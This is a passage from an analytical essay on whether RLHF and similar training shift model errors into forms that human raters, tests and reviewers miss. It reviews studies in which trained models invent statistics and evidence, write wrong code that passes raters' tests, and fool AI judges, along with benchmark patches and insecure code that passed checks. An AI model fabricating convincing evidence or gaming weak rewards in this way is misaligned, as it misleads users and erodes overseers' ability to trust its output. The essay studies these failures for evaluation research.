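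Cohen and colleagues also looked at firms with a strong motive to manipulate earnings, such as those whose profit only just matched or beat the previous year's. Among these firms, discretionary accruals fell from 4.8 to 2.9 percent of assets after the Act, and a combined score for real earnings management rose from −0.103 to 0.004. The score is crude because it adds up the three real measures, although manipulation should raise production costs and lower discretionary spending.

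This looks like migration, but the evidence is weaker than for barnyard grass. An unusual level of spending may be an honest business decision. Across all firms, the combined score had already risen above trend in the scandal years, before the Act existed. Firms that just met their targets also scored lower than other firms, both before and after 2002, which is odd if they were meeting those targets through real earnings management. Cohen and colleagues do not attribute the shift to the Act alone, because investors, auditors and regulators all became more vigilant at about the same time. They also cannot say whether earnings management as a whole went up or down.

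Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) repeated the study "with mixed success" in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* They supported many of its conclusions, but found that the two trends depend on some research design choices and that the tendency to substitute one method for the other weakened after the Act.

### Three ingredients of migration

Migration requires variation, selection by a detector with lasting blind spots, and a way for the survivors to shape what comes next. Barnyard grass met all three conditions. The plants differed in shape and colour, farmers kept pulling up the ones that stood out, and the rest passed on their genes. Software bugs also vary, and a fixed set of tests selects among them, but they don't meet the third condition because surviving bugs don't reproduce.

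A feature that helps a population escape detection can spread even if the detector adapts somewhat, as long as the feature keeps helping for long enough. Jays adjusted their searching, and camouflage still increased because well-hidden moths remained harder to find.

Managers can adapt without the generations that weeds need, because they learn. In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, cited by Cohen and colleagues, 80 percent of managers said they would cut discretionary spending to meet an earnings target. People who already know of an alternative can switch to it as soon as they expect closer scrutiny, before anyone has caught them.

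RLHF also has all three ingredients: the model's varied answers, the reward model's scores and the training updates. Errors can therefore migrate to forms that raters miss, but this is not inevitable.

### Changing the detector

In software, adding a different method of inspection works well because the remaining bugs don't adapt to it. If a code reviewer finds a bug that the tests missed, fixing it doesn't make the reviewer's next search harder. Beizer also advised teams to keep statistics on their bugs by type, because otherwise they can't know how much less effective their tests have become. He describes a company that tests release 3.4 long and hard, ships it with complete confidence, and sees it fail worse than any earlier release.

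A new detector may work only for a time against a population that adapts. Herbicides kill plants through their biochemistry, so looking like rice doesn't protect a weed from them. Longjiang Fan, who led the barnyard grass research, asks in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* whether the weed is now losing its resemblance to rice. But herbicides have selected for resistance instead, and the vast majority of herbicide types now have at least one resistant species. McElroy counts this as another form of mimicry, because a resistant weed resembles the crop in the one respect that affects whether the herbicide kills it. He expects weeds to adapt to any herbicide that farmers use over a large enough area for long enough. He also warns that weeding robots, which use sensors to recognise weeds, could bring visual mimicry back.

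Farmers sometimes gained an advantage by checking at a different time. Vavilov recorded that some in Afghanistan waited until the rye in their wheat fields had grown taller than the wheat, then mowed off the tops. Young rye is hard to pick out by eye until it stands above the wheat. Farmers who mowed this way were exempt from taxes.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly strengthened scrutiny of financial reporting, where accruals were already easier to scrutinize. It also made executives return incentive pay after serious misreporting. But real earnings management, such as cutting a research budget, isn't misreporting, so the Act left much of the reward for it in place. Cohen and colleagues found that after 2002 the link between executives' unvested stock options and discretionary accruals weakened, while the link with real earnings management moved in the opposite direction.

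A test that played no part in the selection can be more reliable than one that did. McElroy describes a weed in lentil fields that had flat seeds like a lentil's, so seed cleaning couldn't remove it. It otherwise looked like common vetch, which normally has round seeds. Soviet followers of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, claimed that lentils had turned into vetch. In 1959 D. G. Rowlands showed that the weed was vetch by crossing it with both plants. It didn't breed with lentils, but it bred with round-seeded vetch, and two generations later round seeds outnumbered flat ones by three to one, the ordinary ratio for a single inherited trait. Seed cleaning had selected for flat seeds over generations, but not for the ability to breed with lentils, so the crossing test still gave the right answer.

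## Controlled tests of whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch

In the best-known experiment on RLHF, Wen and colleagues trained language models on stand-ins for human approval, had people judge the outputs, and compared those judgments with a separate standard of correctness, stricter than the one used in the training reward.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading comprehension questions came from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each question originally had four answers. The researchers kept only the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answer. The programming tasks came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. A Python program counted as correct only if it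 passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

The tests used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Each model had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Both were first trained to imitate example answers.

The reading model then went through RLHF twice, each time from the same starting point but with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. The general reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers.

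There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how their raters worked in a pilot study. The raters wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Wen and colleagues based the training reward on this habit, giving full marks to any program that passed the two easiest official tests. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts, which was 0.63. Human verdicts correlated less with actual correctness, at 0.49.

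Thirty-five raters judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly in a practice phase, so the remaining raters were better than most. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, never judged the same question twice, and didn't know which model had produced an output.

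### More approval without more correct answers

| Training reward | Approval | Correctness | Evaluation error | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

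With the task-specific reward, raters ended up misjudging 58.5 percent of answers, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

Wen and colleagues compared false approval rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Without that restriction, the rate could have risen just because training fixed the errors that raters catch easily and left the harder ones. On the same failed questions, a rise means that training replaced wrong answers that raters caught with wrong answers that they approved.

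We can also use the published figures to estimate the change in the share of all outputs that were wrong but approved. Under residue, this share cannot rise if raters stay equally skilled. The evaluation error is the sum of the wrong-but-approved and right-but-rejected shares, and approval minus correctness is the first share minus the second. Adding the changes in these two quantities and halving the result therefore gives the change in the wrong-but-approved share. For the general reward model, this is (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points. If correctness stayed exactly level in the other two experiments, the share rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward model and 14 in programming.

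Each experiment used only 250 questions, about 100 of which both versions got wrong. If one rater judged each output, chance could move the difference between two false approval rates by roughly 13 points either way. The rises of 18 to 24 points are therefore probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

The error rate rose for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76 percent with the general one, and 90 percent in programming, so the extra mistakes did not come from a few gullible people. With only ten programmers, the increase in programming was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, against the conventional limit of 0.05). Raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote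 slightly more tests.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. Raters judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, more than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers convincing.

### How the wrong answers changed

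The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before RLHF but were more persuasive afterward. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues identify as made up. A rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model was also better at picking real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who checked them.

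The trained model's arguments also became more consistent. In one example, the untrained model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, and the rater noticed. The trained model defended its wrong answer from start to finish. It also confused cause and effect, as the untrained model had, but less obviously.

Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote, but afterward they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. The model had never seen those tests, so what it learned from the two easiest official tests must have carried over to the similar tests that people write.

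In one problem, a program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked back at earlier people in the queue without checking that there were any, a common mistake that the raters spotted. The trained model's program included the check and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so raters relied more on tests, which the model had in effect learned to pass.

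An error can be harder to notice and also larger. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the official tests. Wen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their results and did not count how often each kind of error occurred.

They also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a certain cue. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing.

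### Stories cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had meant to build on these results, but their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, became the most serious challenge to them. They reran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and again saw reward rise and accuracy fall slightly. But each trained model gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Before RLHF, the model had already answered B to 88.5 percent of questions.

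Chandna and colleagues traced the likely cause to the code that prepared the stories, which cut them to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of their average length. They gave the full and shortened versions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for 86 to 88 percent of questions.

The reward models had even less information. During RLHF, both received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, without any of the story. The task-specific one had also learned from human verdicts without seeing the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper, by Wen and colleagues, mentions none of this. An appendix table in that paper does list the training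 inputs without the story, but the text doesn't discuss the omission.

On most questions, then, the model could not reliably find the right answer and the reward model could not reliably recognise it. The earlier calculations predict migration under these conditions.

In the control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly and it improved, which complicates this account. If the control used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something from them or from the wording of the options. In that case, the reward models' inability to check answers may have mattered as much as the missing text.

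### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave the complete story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process a text that long, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49 percent before RLHF to 72 percent after. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52 percent to about 50.

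To find out how much the missing text mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full text. Reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls, didn't return. The decline in the original experiment must therefore have depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

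But raters can be misled even when accuracy doesn't fall. A model whose accuracy stays at 50 percent while its arguments grow more convincing would not count as reward hacking under that definition, yet it would produce much the same pattern that Wen and colleagues found. Ruling this out would require showing the answers to people, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

The same gap limits what we can conclude from the successful repair, because nobody measured how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. Wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 percent of the total. If raters' false approval rate still rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, as in the original experiment, the share of answers that were both wrong and approved would drop from about 24 to 20 percent. Fewer errors would get past raters, even though raters would catch a smaller share of them. The false approval rate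 would have to reach about 85 percent for as many errors to get past raters as at the start.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments. They argue that the other reading experiment has the same flaws, because its reward model also never saw the story, but they didn't test this. They spent less time on the programming experiment. They estimate that its code cut off 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs and would help explain why they became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

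The programming result is therefore more robust. The model received most of the problem descriptions intact, and a correct program always earned full reward, but so did a wrong program that passed the two easiest tests. The starting model solved only about 35 percent of the problems. For many of the others, a program that passed two easy tests may have been the best it could produce.

### The original authors' reply

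The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They wanted to see what happens under weak supervision, and they never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also pointed out that common training software cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept those cuts.

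The point about weak supervision has some merit. People often rate answers without reading the sources, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score answers the same way. But the raters in this study had the passage and three minutes to consult it, so they had information that the reward model lacked. The reply also describes the experiment as a model organism, an artificial example built to study a problem. Wen and colleagues originally presented it as a test of "standard, innocuous practices", so readers could reasonably take its numbers as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

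The human results hold despite the criticism. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after training, even though they had the evidence available and money at stake. The number of wrong answers they approved also rose. Errors therefore shifted to forms that raters miss, but in conditions where the model largely could not reach correct answers. The results do not show how much errors would shift, if at all, when the model has what it needs to answer and the reward model can check the result.

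Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers use hired raters instead.

### Newer experiments with people and AI judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with complete stories. The closest newer study with people is *RLHS* (2025). Participants consulted an AI shopping assistant, decided whether to buy an item and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. An assistant trained on immediate ratings at first scored marginally higher than one trained on ratings that evaluators gave after seeing simulated outcomes, but satisfaction with it fell significantly in the second round.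 This is good evidence that immediate approval can reward bad advice. However, the study compared two trained assistants, so it can't show whether either gave more bad advice than it had before training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 percent of its responses received the top rating, a large increase. On a shopping benchmark, four kinds of misleading language became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The growth in each category suggests that errors shifted to forms that raters miss, but misleading language is not the same as an error that a rater failed to catch.

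*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) counted the fabricated claims made by models that were rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. On one set of test cases with a stubborn listener, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. However, this reward took no account of truth, while raters in ordinary RLHF are at least trying to reward good answers.

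Other experiments replace the human rater with an AI judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers trained a model through self-play to satisfy such a judge. The model's true accuracy stayed essentially the same, but the judge approved wrong answers more often, as the human raters did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) includes a control for whether models could have learned to answer correctly. It trained small models either on an AI judge's approval or on true correctness. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training on correctness raised accuracy by about 5 points, while training on the judge's approval left it flat, so the model could have improved with a different reward. In one answer that the stronger judge accepted, the model worked through a word problem fluently and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of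 41. A model with 0.5 billion parameters showed no detectable improvement under either reward, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge. The correctness runs used only two random starting points for each model, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

### Counting errors by type

Researchers need to count errors by type to tell whether hard-to-catch errors were left over after training removed the others (residue) or whether training produced more of them (migration). Wen and colleagues' study had several parts of the design this requires, including blinded raters and a comparison with the starting model. But they recorded only whether each answer was right, so an answer that contradicted itself counted the same as one that rested on an invented quotation.

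The experiment should start with tasks the model can learn, which researchers could confirm by training a copy directly on correctness. They should also include harder tasks, where errors are more likely to shift to forms that raters miss, and report those results separately. Another copy could receive the same amount of training by imitation, to show whether any change comes from RLHF specifically or would follow from any further training. Saving the model at several points during RLHF would also help, because subtle errors can become more common early on and rarer later.

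Experts with no time limit would then examine a random sample of outputs from the starting model and each later version, including outputs that raters had rejected. The experts shouldn't know which version produced an output or what the raters thought of it. They would sort the errors into types agreed in advance, adding new types if needed. Ordinary raters would judge the same outputs under their usual time limits. The researchers would then know how common each type of error is (e_i in the earlier formulas) and how often raters catch it (d_i).

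A fall in the overall detection rate reflects migration only if the types of error that raters usually miss have become more common. The types need to be narrow enough to capture how an error is presented. Broad types might group a bug in a short helper function with the same bug inside tangled loops, which would hide the fact that training has made the bug harder to find.

Tests also need to count errors in absolute numbers. *FAPO* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, tracked solutions that reach the right final answer through flawed steps. These stayed at about 30 percent of accepted solutions during training while accuracy rose. The number of flawed solutions therefore grew along with the number accepted, although some of them may have replaced solutions with wrong final answers.

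Such an experiment would be expensive because experts would have to check every output. In the earlier invented example, partial migration raised subtle errors from 100 to 180 per 1,000 outputs. Researchers would need about 290 outputs from each version of the model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise that large at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect a rise from 100 to 130, they would need about 1,800 from each.

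## Bugs that pass tests and code review

Developers usually test and review code before accepting it. Automatic tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In code review, another developer reads the change and decides whether it makes sense. A bug can get past both if no test triggers it and the code looks reasonable to the reviewer.

The Python function below should take a permission away from a user by removing every matching entry from the user's list.

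```python
def revoke(permissions, name):
    for p in permissions:
        if p == name:
            permissions.remove(p)
    return permissions
```

Suppose a tester revokes "write" from the list *read, write*. The function correctly returns *read*. It also returns *read* when given *write, read, write*, so it seems to handle duplicates. But when given *read, write, write*, it returns *read, write*, so the user can still write.

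Python loops over a list by position. When the function removes the second entry, the third moves into second place, and the loop goes on to the third place, which is now empty. The function therefore skips the entry after each one it removes. It also skipped an entry in the second test, but that entry was "read", which should have stayed anyway.

The code reads almost like a plain-English description of the task, so a hurried reviewer may well approve it, though an experienced Python programmer might recognise a common mistake. A training reward based on the first two tests would give this function the same full marks as a correct one.

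### What tests and reviewers miss

The bug in `revoke` appears only when the input has two matching entries in a row, which is unusual. Even a small program has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, and a developer who didn't think of a case when writing the code may not think of it when writing the tests.

The function also removes entries from the original list instead of working on a copy, which no test of its return value can reveal. This is a bug if other parts of the program still need the full list, but the one-sentence task description doesn't specify whether they do.

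Concurrency bugs depend on timing. Suppose two requests to withdraw money from the same account arrive together. Each checks the balance before the other has deducted anything, and both succeed although there is only enough money for one. An ordinary test runs the requests one after the other, so it passes. A reviewer reading the lines in order sees a balance check followed by a withdrawal, which looks correct.

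Security flaws can go unnoticed in normal use. Most tests check that a program does what its users want, but a vulnerability is something the program also allows and shouldn't. Someone who arranged to be granted the same permission twice in a row would still have it after `revoke` ran.

### Wrong patches that passed

Much of the evidence on accepted but wrong code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents fix problems in real Python projects. The agent gets a problem report from GitHub and the project's code from before the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. To pass, the patch must make certain failing tests succeed without breaking tests that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented 500 screened tasks and treated success on the tests that had been failing as proof that a patch "solves the issue."

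SWE-bench tests a patch by running only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed these tests. When the researchers ran the rest of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8 percent) turned out to be wrong.

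To look for errors that even the full set of tests missed, the researchers gave a language model the agent's patch and the developers' own fix, and asked it to write tests that one would pass and the other would fail. The model succeeded for 29.6 percent of the patches. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the problem report didn't specify what the program should do where the two versions differed.

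From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 percent of the patches that passed were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. The estimate counts only the patches they were certain were wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31 percent.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In one case, SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but SymPy then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. To find the mistake, Wang and colleagues had to compare the two patches and also read the definitions of other functions in the library, which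 a reviewer who looks only at the changed lines would not see.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write extra tests. They found that the existing tests were too weak on 26 of the 500 tasks, and that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks were wrong (15.7 percent). This rate covers only tasks with known gaps in their tests, so it isn't comparable with the 11 percent estimate. They traced another group of wrongly passed patches to faulty software for reading the test results, rather than to weak tests.

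Yu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. An agent's patch removed missing values from the x and y lists separately and stopped with an error if the lists then differed in length. The patch passed the original test, which had values missing from both x and y, but failed when the researchers tried data with a value missing only from x.

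Ninety-three professional developers screened the benchmark before its release but did not catch these weak tests. They were mainly looking for the opposite fault, tests that reject good solutions.

Both studies show that tests missed errors, but neither compared a model with an earlier version of itself, so they can't show that training shifted errors to forms that tests miss. Wen and colleagues made that comparison in their programming experiment.

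### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail a patch that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4 percent of the tasks.

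In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, required a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different one would fail. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests required features that the task description didn't mention. One task described one bug in a SymPy function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

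The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. Flawed tasks are probably less common among the other 362 than among those audited, because OpenAI picked tasks for its audit that a strong model often failed.

A model can still pass a flawed test if it memorized the original fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from a project's release notes.

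Wrongly rejected patches can offset wrongly accepted ones in a benchmark score, as in the earlier table of 1,000 outputs. The audit shows that a high failure rate is an unreliable measure of a model's mistakes. It is not evidence about whether training moved those mistakes to places that tests miss.

### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, apply a broader standard than tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three projects review 265 test-passing patches from five models released in 2024 and 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers where a patch came from, and it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted.

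The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so their verdicts depended partly on taste or chance. METR allowed for this by treating 68 percent as a perfect score, and still found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which aren't bugs in the sense used here. But the technology news site The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors, where the agent had not fixed the underlying problem. The maintainers found these errors without being able to run the tests, so careful reading by someone who knows a project does catch errors that its tests miss. The AI agents had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise a patch after a reviewer objects.

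METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one of those problems. That rate is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4 percent, but OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for a strong model, and 27 problems is a small sample.

In METR's comparison of successive models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed despite faults in their core function. Both models worked on the same problems, so the total number of such patches grew. This would be expected if feedback training shifted errors into forms that tests miss, but it may also have happened because a stronger model gets closer to a solution on problems where its predecessor failed outright. The two models also differ in far more than their feedback training.

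The later models didn't follow this pattern. Claude Opus 4 mainly replaced test failures with patches that had poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. Across all five models, the gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts widened by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR calls this weak evidence, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when limited to models that were the best available at release.

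### Code that works but isn't secure

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether code written by AI agents worked and whether it was secure. Their benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 features from open-source projects. Human programmers had originally written each feature with a security flaw, which they later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature's code and asked an agent to write it from a description of what it should do. They reminded the agents to consider security in general but didn't mention the particular risk.

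The most successful agent, Claude 4 Sonnet running in the SWE-agent framework, produced working code for 57 percent of the features. Only 11.8 percent of its solutions were both working and secure, so about four fifths of the working ones were vulnerable. That proportion doesn't apply to code in general, because Zhao and colleagues chose features whose original human versions would also have passed the functional tests and failed the security tests.

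One of the features checks passwords in Django, a framework for building websites. Some accounts have no usable password, and the agent's code rejected those logins immediately. That result is correct, and stopping early looks like sensible programming. But the secure version performs a fake check first, so that every login takes about the same time. Without that delay, an attacker can work out which usernames exist by measuring how quickly the site responds.

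When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, and the share that worked fell slightly.

The study also compared two generations of Google's Gemini model in three agent frameworks. The last column of the table shows the working solutions minus the secure ones.

| Framework | Model | Works | Works and secure | Works but vulnerable |
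|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3 Pro | 50.5% | 10.8% | 39.7% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro | 34.9% | 6.5% | 28.4% |

Code that works but is vulnerable became at least twice as common in every framework. Anyone who checked only whether the code worked would have seen a large improvement while accepting many more security flaws than before. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that current training for reasoning improves functionality much more than security.

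Much of the increase could again come from the stronger model finishing tasks that the older one couldn't. To allow for this, the paper also compares the models on only the tasks that all four tested models solved. On those tasks, 30.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, against 21.4 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's. This would be better evidence of migration, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any framework, so the difference may be only a few solutions. In SWE-agent, the newer model was the more secure of the two. The models also differ in many ways, so even a reliable difference wouldn't show that feedback training caused it.

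### Bugs that nobody noticed

Companies often judge the quality of code in use by how often developers revert (undo) changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The share that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly.

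A steady revert rate is some reassurance about conspicuous bugs, since developers would probably soon revert a change that took the company's product offline. But they can revert a change only after someone notices a problem. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 bugs, and developers notice 30 of them and revert those changes, for a revert rate of 3 percent. If the next 1,000 changes contain 150 bugs and developers again notice only 30, the revert rate is still 3 percent.

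Developers at this company had less time to notice problems. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers reviewed 84 percent by the end, up from about 19 percent, but He and colleagues note that research on how well they work has only just begun.

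Less thorough review lowers the detection rate even if the mix of errors in the code stays the same. A company could mistake this drop for a shift toward errors that reviewers miss, even though the model has not changed.

The decline in review may not be limited to one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects and found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell over time. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may have accounted for it.

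He and colleagues compared code changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9 percent more comments, which suggests that people weren't simply approving AI code without checking it.

Revert rates also miss bugs that developers repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Reverts come later than the changes they undo, so when output is growing fast, a month's reverts look small beside that month's new work. He and colleagues therefore looked at bug fixes too. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. They call the link between the change and the fix coarse because they couldn't tell whether the fix touched the same files.

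Over the whole period, however, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold growth in all pull requests in the same analysis. Developers may have been fixing more new bugs or more old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's records of reported problems.

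## Factual errors buried in long answers

To find a false statement in a long factual answer, a rater has to look up the claims one by one because there are no tests to run. This is slow and expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues paid three professional annotators to check 1,913 claims from AI models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, and checking cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer.

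The annotators found that 21 percent of the claims they could confirm or refute were false. Users of current models would probably see a lower rate, because these questions came from misinformation and the models date from about 2023 and 2024.

### How length hides errors

Suppose 98 percent of a model's claims are true and its errors are independent of one another. An answer with 50 claims then has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of being entirely correct, compared with 82 percent for an answer with 10 claims.

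Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, one of them false, and a rater checks five at random. The rater has a 12.5 percent chance of finding the false claim. If the answer had only five claims, the rater would always find it. A rater who checks a fixed number of claims is therefore more likely to miss the same error in a long answer than in a short one.

The table combines the two calculations for a model that is right on 98 percent of claims and a rater who checks five claims per answer and rejects the answer if any of the five is false.

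| Claims per answer | Answers with a false claim | Answers the rater rejects | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 53% |
| 40 | 55.4% | 9.6% | 17% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 9.6% | 15% |

Suppose 2 percent of a model's claims are false and a rater checks five claims in each answer. The rater will find an error in 9.6 percent of answers, whatever their length. If raters like detail and training lengthens answers from 10 claims to 40, the share of answers with an error triples, but the measured error rate stays at 9.6 percent. Errors would have shifted to a form that raters miss, even though the model is as accurate per claim as before.

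A single false claim also has little effect on the reward. Suppose a rater compares two 40-claim answers that are equally good except that one contains a false claim. The rater checks five claims in that answer, chooses the other answer if they find the mistake, and otherwise picks at random. The rater therefore chooses the correct answer 56 percent of the time, so the reward model learns to score it about 0.25 points higher. The confident wrong date in the earlier example gained 0.4 points from its tone, which would more than cancel this difference.

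Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that knows little about a subject may get several facts wrong at once. Clusters are easier to find. If four of the 40 claims are false, a rater who checks five at random will find at least one false claim 43 percent of the time. Real raters also don't choose claims at random. They probably check the ones that look doubtful, which works only if false claims look more doubtful than true ones.

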